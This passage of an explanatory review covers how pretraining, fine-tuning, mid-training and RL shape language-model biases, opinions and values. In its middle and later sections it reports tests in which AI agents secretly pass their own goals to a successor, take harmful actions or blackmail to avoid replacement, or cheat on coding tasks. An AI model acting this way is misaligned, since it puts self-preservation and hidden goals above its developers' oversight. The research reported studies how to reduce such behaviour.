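Developers can also protect old abilities by mixing old material into SFT. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. Fully optimized SFT on new examples alone gives the old behaviour no weight, but if a tenth of the examples show the old behaviour, it keeps a tenth of the weight. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the model answer old questions again and adds its good answers to the SFT data, which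 reduces forgetting. Using the model's low-scoring answers worked less well than ordinary replay, so an answer's quality matters even when the model wrote it.

### When one fine-tuning stage follows another

One stage can also erase what the model learned in another. Developers usually run SFT before RL, partly because SFT tends to undo what the model learned in RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes this to SFT's much larger weight changes and suggests that RL might undo SFT instead if RL's changes were larger.

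RL usually follows SFT and can restore some of what SFT erases. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that models' performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem peaked during SFT and then declined. RL recovered part of the loss but generally did not take the models past their earlier peak. A developer who compares the RL model only with the final SFT model could therefore mistake this recovery for a new ability.

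## Swapping the pretrained model under the same fine-tuning data

The experiments on forgetting mostly compare training runs that start from the same model, so they provide little evidence of how much of the final behaviour comes from that model. Biologists have a similar problem when they try to separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing. In a cross-fostering study, they move newborn animals between litters so that foster parents raise some of them. Traits these animals share with their birth parents are probably inherited, and traits they share with their foster parents probably come from upbringing.

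### Exchanging two instruction datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran the closest equivalent for language models. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset associated with each. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations with an assistant. T5's was Flan, which collects more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The experiment had four steps:

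1. They fine-tuned each model on its own dataset and, separately, on the other model's. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.
2. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights.
3. They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people.
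4. They treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether models lay closer to others with the same pretraining or to others with the same instruction data.

Anchoring is one of the 32 biases. In one test, the model plays a quality manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to use for a new protocol. One version of the prompt asks only for the share. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. That number carries no useful information, so a model that picks a higher share after reading it has been anchored. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means the extra question made no difference, and a negative score means it had the opposite of the effect expected in people.

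These are the average scores over three seeds for anchoring and three other biases:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Framing (wording changes the choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

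The first three rows change a great deal with the pretrained model but barely with the instruction data. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends more on the instruction data, appearing in both models after Tulu-2 and in neither after Flan. A calculation from the published averages shows that the pretrained model made the larger difference for 18 of the 32 biases and the instruction data for 13, with one tie.

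Itzhak and colleagues measured the overall pattern with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. On average, models with different pretraining were 12% further apart than models that shared it, compared with 4% for instruction data. When the researchers used scores from individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both better than chance.

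Pretraining therefore has the larger influence, but the groups overlap heavily. Chance also affects scores for individual biases. For example, T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring members of its own group in three runs that differed only in the random seed.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, complicates the title's claim that pretraining plants the biases. Before fine-tuning, OLMo's bias score on valid arguments was 0.04 and T5's was −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The bias appeared during fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the pretrained model regardless of the fine-tuning dataset. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Genes can similarly affect how an animal responds to its upbringing. But belief bias isn't typical, because the researchers included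 it after seeing that fine-tuning had pushed the two original models in opposite directions.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment is more like fostering between species than between litters. The researchers also used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, but might limit how far fine-tuning can move a model. To check this, they looked at six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B. Grouping by pretraining again did better, with a silhouette score of 0.096 against 0.014.

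*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining text by comparing 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the mixture of text they were pretrained on. It measured social stereotyping by how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that reversed the stereotype. On one test, where 50% would mean no preference, a model trained on one large web collection scored 61.0% and a model trained on another scored 61.9%. Scores for individual types of stereotype differed more, but not in a consistent direction. So changing the pretraining text doesn't necessarily change a model's biases much, perhaps because large web collections contain similar stereotypes. Some of the gap between OLMo and T5 may come from their design.

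### Stated opinions during fine-tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied opinions instead of errors of judgement, and found that SFT played a much larger role. They started from four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They fine-tuned each one on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, or on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a language model wrote. They then applied preference training, using three algorithms and two popular sets of human or AI judgements.

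Throughout training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the model's value on a topic was the average of these probabilities over all its answers. For example, a model whose answers usually oppose closing the borders has a pro-immigration value. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

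SFT changed the answers quickly. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples relevant to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

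The other pretrained models showed the same general pattern, so this study also contains a kind of cross-fostering experiment, with four pretrained models as birth parents and two fine-tuning datasets as foster parents. This time the models took after their foster parents. Bhatia and colleagues didn't measure how closely the models clustered, so the size of the effect can't be compared directly with the results for cognitive biases. Neutrality may also be partly a style of answering, because the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and a model can learn to do that without changing any view it would express if pressed.

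Preference training usually had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which is a little too strong, since the SimPO and PPO algorithms raised support on climate change by 0.27 and 0.20. Both effects are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

The researchers suspected that the preference data was the reason. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and seldom in the position they take. So they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour and one against, and marked the supportive answer as preferred. With this data, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. PPO's KL penalty probably prevented a change, since the model's values moved further when the penalty was weaker. All three algorithms used the same optimizer,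 starting SFT model and preferences, yet their results differed. The objective wasn't the only difference between them, though, because PPO also has the model write its own answers during training.

The findings on biases and opinions are compatible because the two studies compare different stages. Itzhak and colleagues compared the effects of pretraining and SFT, while Bhatia and colleagues compared those of SFT and preference training and deliberately left out pretraining. Biases and opinions could also plausibly form at different stages. An instruction dataset may contain many answers to political questions, and a model can copy their stance directly. The dataset probably contains very few examples of how an irrelevant percentage should affect a manager's budget, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

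### Which stage other traits come from

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation. They asked models to make thousands of arbitrary choices, then put the same choice in 30 everyday settings to test whether the models' habits persisted. When asked for a random popular butterfly, a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model always gave "Monarch", and it usually gave the same answer when asked which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of attempts, but this fell to 13% in other settings, such as choosing a raffle ticket. Vo and colleagues call the butterfly a deep bias and the number a shallow one.

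They then measured both kinds at each stage of OLMo 3's training, as a percentage of all 4,442 choices:

| Stage | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After DPO and RL | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The pretrained model already preferred the Monarch butterfly. It also always chose 1 as its random number, and the SFT data included an answer that suggested 42. In general, the more consistent a preference was when the question was reworded, the more likely it was to match the pretrained model's top choice. If political stances work the same way, a model's answer to one form of a question may come from SFT while its more stable leanings come from pretraining. But choosing a butterfly is very different from taking a political stance, and none of these studies tested the same opinions both ways.

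Further fine-tuning removed about 40% of both deep and shallow biases. Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove, but they base this on a drop of 4.5 percentage points for deep biases and 10.3 for shallow ones, and there were far fewer deep biases to begin with.

Political leaning is harder to assign to one stage. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the positions that OLMo 3's training documents take on eight policy issues and compared them with the model's own. The correlation was 0.92 between the main pretraining data and the pretrained model, and 0.96 between the SFT data and the model after SFT. The pretrained model already leaned the same way as the finished one, and later training mostly strengthened its positions. The SFT data had 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning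 one, compared with 1.8 in the main pretraining data. But because both datasets lean in the same direction on all eight issues, the model would match the SFT data fairly well even if SFT had taught it nothing about politics.

A model's ability to play a character appears very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Adding such a vector makes the model show more of the trait. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining still worked on the finished chat model. SFT weakened the effect of only the rudeness vector, while DPO weakened the effects of the malice and sycophancy vectors. The concepts of these traits therefore originate in pretraining, but a model can represent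 a trait without showing it, so the result leaves open which stage determines how the assistant normally behaves.

For that behaviour, the content of the data can matter more than the stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested whether models favour harmless options even in the user's part of a conversation. In one OLMo chat model, this preference stayed flat until DPO and then jumped. A related reasoning model went through the same stages but never developed it. The chat model's preference data ranked responses by how the assistant behaved in conversation, while the reasoning model's data ranked them by the quality of their reasoning. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training can change a model's values when the preferred and rejected answers differ in values.

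Research on much larger models found a similar result for the later stages. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. Both sets behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and coding tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The researchers limit this claim to Gemini. Their comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, and RL may still have had an indirect effect, because an RL-trained model may have written some of the SFT examples.

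### Does pretraining win only because there is more of it?

OLMo 3's main pretraining dataset is 4.05 terabytes, roughly 1,350 times the size of its SFT dataset, which is about 3 gigabytes. Someone who defends the objection can therefore accept that models take after their pretraining and still deny that pretraining is a separate channel. A student who spends 1,350 hours with one teacher and one hour with another will probably take after the first, even if both teach in the same way.

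*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them, and developers build one by further training an existing language model. One developer trained two reward models on the same preferences, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in this way.

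Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical settings on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. As the quantity explanation predicts, more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the gap had largely faded at around 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models, trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a wide gap, although the training method used for that pair was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

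The amount of training text explains the results for opinions less well. The smaller Llama model's shift towards neutrality on immigration was nearly complete after about 69,000 WildChat conversations, a tiny fraction of the amount of text used in its pretraining. If influence depended only on the amount of text, so little data couldn't have changed the model's answers so much.

Evidence on when traits form during pretraining supports the same conclusion. Yahia and colleagues found that a small OLMo 2 model acquired most of its stereotypes in the first 7% of pretraining and that the other 93% changed them little, so most of the extra volume was unnecessary for that trait. But even a small fraction of pretraining is a lot of text. The malice vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, probably around ten times the size of OLMo 3's whole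 SFT dataset. Pretraining also comes first and starts from random weights, so an early effect could be due to its position in the sequence.

A proper control would give both stages the same amount of data. A model with random weights would be trained on collection A or B, then on collection C or D for the same number of tokens at the same learning rate. C and D would have to differ about as much as A and B do, since training on two similar datasets can't make models very different. If the finished models grouped by their first collection, early training would have a special influence that volume can't explain. If they grouped by their second, pretraining's usual advantage would come from its size, because later text would have more influence when the amounts were equal. If both collections mattered equally, the stages would look like one continuous process, as the objection claims.

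None of the studies described here ran that control. Christian and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data about eightfold but kept pretraining fixed. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several different collections but decided it would cost too much. The 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared would make a partial version much cheaper, because they already share a design and differ only in their pretraining text. Researchers could fine-tune each of them on Tulu-2 and on Flan, then keep adding instruction data to measure how much is needed before the models no longer group by pretraining text.

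## Teaching the same thing at a different stage

Pretraining comes first and uses far more text than any later stage, so its influence could come from its position or its size. Researchers can try to separate the two by moving material to a different point in training. If only the data and the objective mattered, the material would have the same effect at any point.

Even a single learning process can be sensitive to the order of lessons. Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it 10% of the way towards the current lesson's target value. After ten steps on lesson A and ten on lesson B, the final value is a mixture of 65% B, 23% A and 12% the starting value. Swapping the lessons swaps their shares. The later lesson has the larger share in either order, but lowering the learning rate can reverse this. If developers cut the step from 10% to 2% before lesson B, the final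 value is 53% A and 18% B.

A difference in timing therefore does not by itself show that two stages are separate channels, because one optimizer can produce that difference from two equally long lessons. Experiments also need to rule out changes in the learning rate, the amount of material and whatever else the model is learning at the time.

### Text about AI, early and late

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents, a stage that developers call mid-training. Some models were also trained on synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set of these documents and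 badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the text.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a separate source and had no matching documents.

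On scenarios with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%, and filtering out most text about AI cut it to 31%. On scenarios without matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

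All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI shrank from about 36 percentage points to 22, so more than half of it remained.

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained other models that read the synthetic documents only during mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on the covered scenarios:

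| Documents | When the model read them | Synthetic tokens | Before SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 |
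| Badly behaved AI | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Badly behaved AI | Very end | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Before SFT, documents shown late in training had a stronger effect, as the one-weight example predicts, even though the late models were trained on less than a tenth as many. After SFT and DPO, models shown late in training documents about badly behaved AI were worse than the ordinary model, while the model shown such documents throughout was better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

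The models that read the documents throughout training also read about eleven times as many, so comparing them with the other models mixes timing with quantity. The two late versions are easier to compare. Both used 500 million synthetic tokens and a learning rate that fell from the same peak to zero. But the documents made up about 1% of the text in mid-training and half of it at the end, so the stronger effect at the end could come from their higher concentration. The researchers could also afford only one training run per condition.

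Mid-training also raised the learning rate again, lengthened the passages the model could read at once, and added multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test. In the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout, bad choices fell substantially early in mid-training, although the share of such documents stayed the same. The researchers could not explain this fall, but it means something besides the synthetic documents was changing the answers.

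*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested the same kind of documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the pretrained model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

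On the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, the models trained on the two sets of documents scored similarly, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made AI alignment a more prominent subject for the models, which would mean that the documents passed on the topic more reliably than the values.

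### Starting safety data at different points in pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they introduced safety data during pretraining. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received safety data from the start, while two others received only safe text until 20% or 60% of training was complete. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers and examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. The fourth model received only safe text throughout.

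The best starting point depended on the test. When the models generated answers normally, those trained on safety data starting at 20% or 60% produced the least harmful text, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four before instruction tuning.

The researchers also tested a method that inserts a special warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, the method discarded possible continuations if the model predicted that the tag was likely to come next. This worked best when the tags had been present from the start of pretraining. Earlier exposure also made it easier to tell safe text from harmful text by looking at the model's internal activity.

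A model that starts receiving safety data at 0% of pretraining gets more of it than one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That is suggestive, but a moderate amount of the data might work best regardless of when a model is trained on it. All the models that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment varied when the data started but not when it stopped.

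None of these experiments separates the effect of the stage at which a model learns something from the effect of forgetting it later. A cleaner experiment would insert the same block of documents early, in the middle or late in training, with the same learning rate and surrounding text. The researchers would test each model twice, once after an equal amount of further training and once at the end of the run. The first test would show whether a model learns the documents better at a particular stage of training. The second would add the effect of forgetting, since a model that saw the documents early has more time to forget them.

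### Never learning something and learning to suppress it

Developers can keep a model from using certain knowledge by removing the relevant text before pretraining or by training the finished model to suppress what it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They used specialized biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the answers relate to biological threats but are not themselves harmful.

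Both approaches worked at first, with little effect on general abilities. Suppression worked slightly better when models chose between listed answers. Filtering worked slightly better when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, a harder test on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

Further training affected the suppressed and filtered models differently. Suppression quickly stopped working, even when the new training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject. The filtered models' scores did not change, because the articles did not contain the missing information. When the new text did cover the subject, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to learning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the suppression methods could withstand.

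The order of training mattered in this experiment. A model that learns something and then learns to suppress it can behave like a model that never learned it, but the two respond very differently to the next round of training. Similarly, a baker who has promised not to use a family recipe can break the promise at once, while one who has never seen the recipe would have to work it out or find a copy.

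The comparison involves more than timing, though, because filtering removes data and suppression adds a new objective that disrupts how the model processes the subject. Quantity also matters. The stricter filter removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless, so 300 million tokens may be too few to replace what the model missed. Filtering also has a limit, because the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

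O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Tice and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points when measured before SFT and DPO, but by only 4 points when measured afterwards. Even without text about how AI behaves, the rest of the training data can still shape a model's behavior.

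### Documents between pretraining and fine-tuning

Mid-training is now common. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that it has no widely accepted definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. These phases often mix general text with code, mathematics and instruction-formatted data.

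*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls mid-training a distinct stage. But mid-training usually keeps pretraining's next-token objective, so by the objection's standard it would be hard to count as a separate channel. It is distinct because several things change at once, and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists better data, a new learning-rate schedule and longer passages. An experiment that moves a lesson into mid-training therefore usually changes all of these.

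The learning rate in one stage can affect how well a model learns in the next. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models do better after SFT if developers skip this step. This complicates the study of loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes harder to train as training goes on, because an unhelpful learning-rate schedule may be what makes a model seem less able to learn.

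Several groups have used this stage to teach values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to American values. Both models then went through SFT on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

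This is strong evidence that the effect of fine-tuning data depends on what the model was trained on before, since the second stage was identical. It does not show that the documents had to come first, because the researchers did not reverse the order.

Li and colleagues also used a test in which an AI agent discovers that its company may replace it and can do something harmful to prevent it. Training on documents that explain the intended values, followed by SFT, cut the rate of harmful actions in Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%. SFT with written reasoning but without the documents left it at 48%. In a newer Qwen model, the advantage of the documents almost disappeared when the researchers used much more SFT data with reasoning. More SFT could therefore partly make up for the absence of the documents.

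Anthropic has used similar documents in training its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AI cut a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. In OpenAI's experiment, the RL included no safety training and most of the differences disappeared. The type of RL is only one possible reason for the different results, because the companies also used different documents and models.

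Kutasov and colleagues also tested the effect of a lesson's format separately from its timing. They rewrote each set of documents as conversations in which someone asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled more facts about the constitution and made up fewer. On open-ended questions about values, the difference between the two formats was smaller. The researchers think documents worked better for facts because models learn during pretraining to treat documents as a source of facts. Some of the apparent effect of a training stage may therefore come from the format developers normally use in it.

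### How much fine-tuning it takes to override the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily later training can reverse this kind of lesson. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and others read about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested the models on voyages where the motives conflicted.

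In GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of documents were enough to determine which motive the model acted on. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with examples favouring the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13% and 46%. The charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit.

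The final stage of training outweighed the earlier documents here despite using only 164 examples, but this may not be mainly because it came last. The fine-tuning examples had almost the same form as the test, while the documents mostly described dispatching instead of presenting dispatching tasks. The researchers could check this by putting the examples before the documents. They also ran most conditions only once.

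The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of fine-tuning that followed. In a Gemma 4 model, the documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL without written reasoning. When the models did write out their reasoning, the charter model often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Someone whose objection treats SFT and RL as interchangeable would not expect this difference, although a single process that depends on both data and objective could still produce it.

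Documents can also limit what a model learns later. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models fine-tuned on risky advice gave bad answers to similar questions 21% of the time if they had first been through a special mid-training stage, and 49% of the time if they had not. But an existing method that adds instructions to the prompt during fine-tuning did better on similar questions and about as well on different ones. Developers can therefore produce this effect during fine-tuning as well as mid-training.

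### Rewards during pretraining

Developers can also move RL to an earlier stage. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads part of an ordinary document, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the next token. It receives a reward only if the prediction matches the document. After "cream the butter and", for example, the model might write that this is the first step of a sponge cake and predict "sugar". Training makes the reasoning that led to the correct prediction more likely.

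*RLP* (2025) uses a more detailed reward. It compares the probability that the model gives the next token after writing a thought with the probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives without one:

reward = log *p*(next token, given the text and the thought) − log *p̄*(next token, given the text alone)

Suppose the copy gives "sugar" a probability of 25%. A thought that raises the probability to 50% gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one that lowers it to 12.5% gets −0.69. The model therefore gets feedback even if it never makes a definite prediction, and nobody has to check its answers.

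Without the reasoning, these methods are very close to ordinary pretraining. As in the three-answer example, rewarding only the correct token gives an average update in the same direction as the pretraining update, scaled down by the token's probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) builds on this connection. It treats the ordinary next-token objective as one of a broader family of reward objectives, and varies the rewards to see how they affect the model's learning in later RL.

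Other projects combine features of different stages. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards a model for predicting the next segment of a document instead of the next token. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies RL in the middle stage. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instead keeps the next-token objective and uses it to teach safety examples earlier than developers usually do, which is during SFT or RL.

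These methods are a problem for any comparison that matches each stage with one channel of human inheritance. If pretraining counts as "culture" because people wrote the text, and RL counts as "individual learning" because the model learns from its own attempts, then Reinforcement Pre-Training has no obvious place. The model writes the reasoning itself, but other people's text determines whether it earns a reward. A baker learns in a similar way when she covers the next line of her grandmother's recipe, tries to work out what it says, and then checks.

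The comparison can still hold if it matches each channel of inheritance to features of training rather than to named stages. For any stage, developers can ask who wrote the text, whether the model made its own attempts, and what determined which attempts were reinforced. A stage can then contain several channels, some of which may also run through other stages.

These experiments also partly support the objection. Developers can move a lesson from one stage to another, change its objective gradually or blend two stages, whereas a child always inherits her genes before she learns anything. The boundaries between training stages are therefore partly engineering choices, even though moving a lesson across them can change what the model learns.

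## Replacing gradient descent with evolution

Moving a lesson from one training stage to another leaves the optimizer unchanged, so it doesn't test the objection's fourth premise, that the update rule is decisive. If that premise is right, replacing gradient descent with something closer to natural selection should change a model more than a new source of data does. Researchers have now trained language models by random mutation and selection, so this prediction can be tested. What the tests show depends partly on how much the two update rules differ.

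### How natural selection can follow a gradient

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1981 that one kind of process, selection by consequences, shapes species, individuals and cultures. Natural selection preserves variants that survive and reproduce, reinforcement preserves behaviour that brings rewards, and cultures preserve practices that help their members. At this level of description, even genes and learning share a mechanism, so the objection's first premise fails.

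In a simple model of evolution, a parent has two offspring, one an exact copy and the other with a tiny mutation that is equally likely to point in any direction. The fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Mutations across the slope of the fitness landscape don't affect survival, so they cancel out on average. Uphill mutations survive more often than downhill ones, so the average step points straight up the slope, as a gradient step does.

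The model applies only if the fitness landscape is fixed, the genome consists of continuous numbers, and mutations are extremely small. It extends to a large population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears. It can also allow for many mutations at once if the population mixes its genes thoroughly.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and gradient descent as the same equation:

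Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Natural selection | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ*θ* | Change in the parameters | Change in a population's average traits | Change in the weights |
| *M* | Metric, which scales the response to the force | How much the traits vary, alone and together | The learning rate |
| *f* | Force, usually the slope of performance | How strongly fitness depends on each trait | The gradient |
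| *b* | Bias, or change from other causes | For example, mutations that favour one direction | Zero in the plain version |
| *ξ* | Noise that averages zero | Chance differences in survival | Chance differences between batches of examples |

Suppose beak depth in a bird population has a variance of 1 mm², and each extra millimetre raises relative fitness by 0.1. Selection then deepens the average beak by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 mm in a generation. Halving the variance would halve this change, just as halving the learning rate halves a gradient step. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, also fits the equation. Its metric shrinks the steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large or noisy, and its bias term carries momentum from earlier steps.

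Frank presents the equation as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It is flexible enough to describe most learning algorithms, so fitting it is weak evidence that two processes are alike. Their similarity depends more on the values of *M*, *f*, *b* and *ξ*.

### The same three numbers in a population and a model

Consider a population in which type A makes up 70%, B 25% and C 5%. B and C each have a growth rate one unit higher than A's, so A grows 0.3 units more slowly than the average and the others grow 0.7 units faster. Each type's share changes at a rate equal to the share times this difference. The results are the same three numbers as the average RL push on the logits in the three-answer model, when B and C both earn a reward of 1:

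| Type or answer | Share or probability | Change in share under selection | RL push on the logit | Resulting change in probability under RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.076 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.175 | +0.175 | +0.069 |
| C | 0.05 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.007 |

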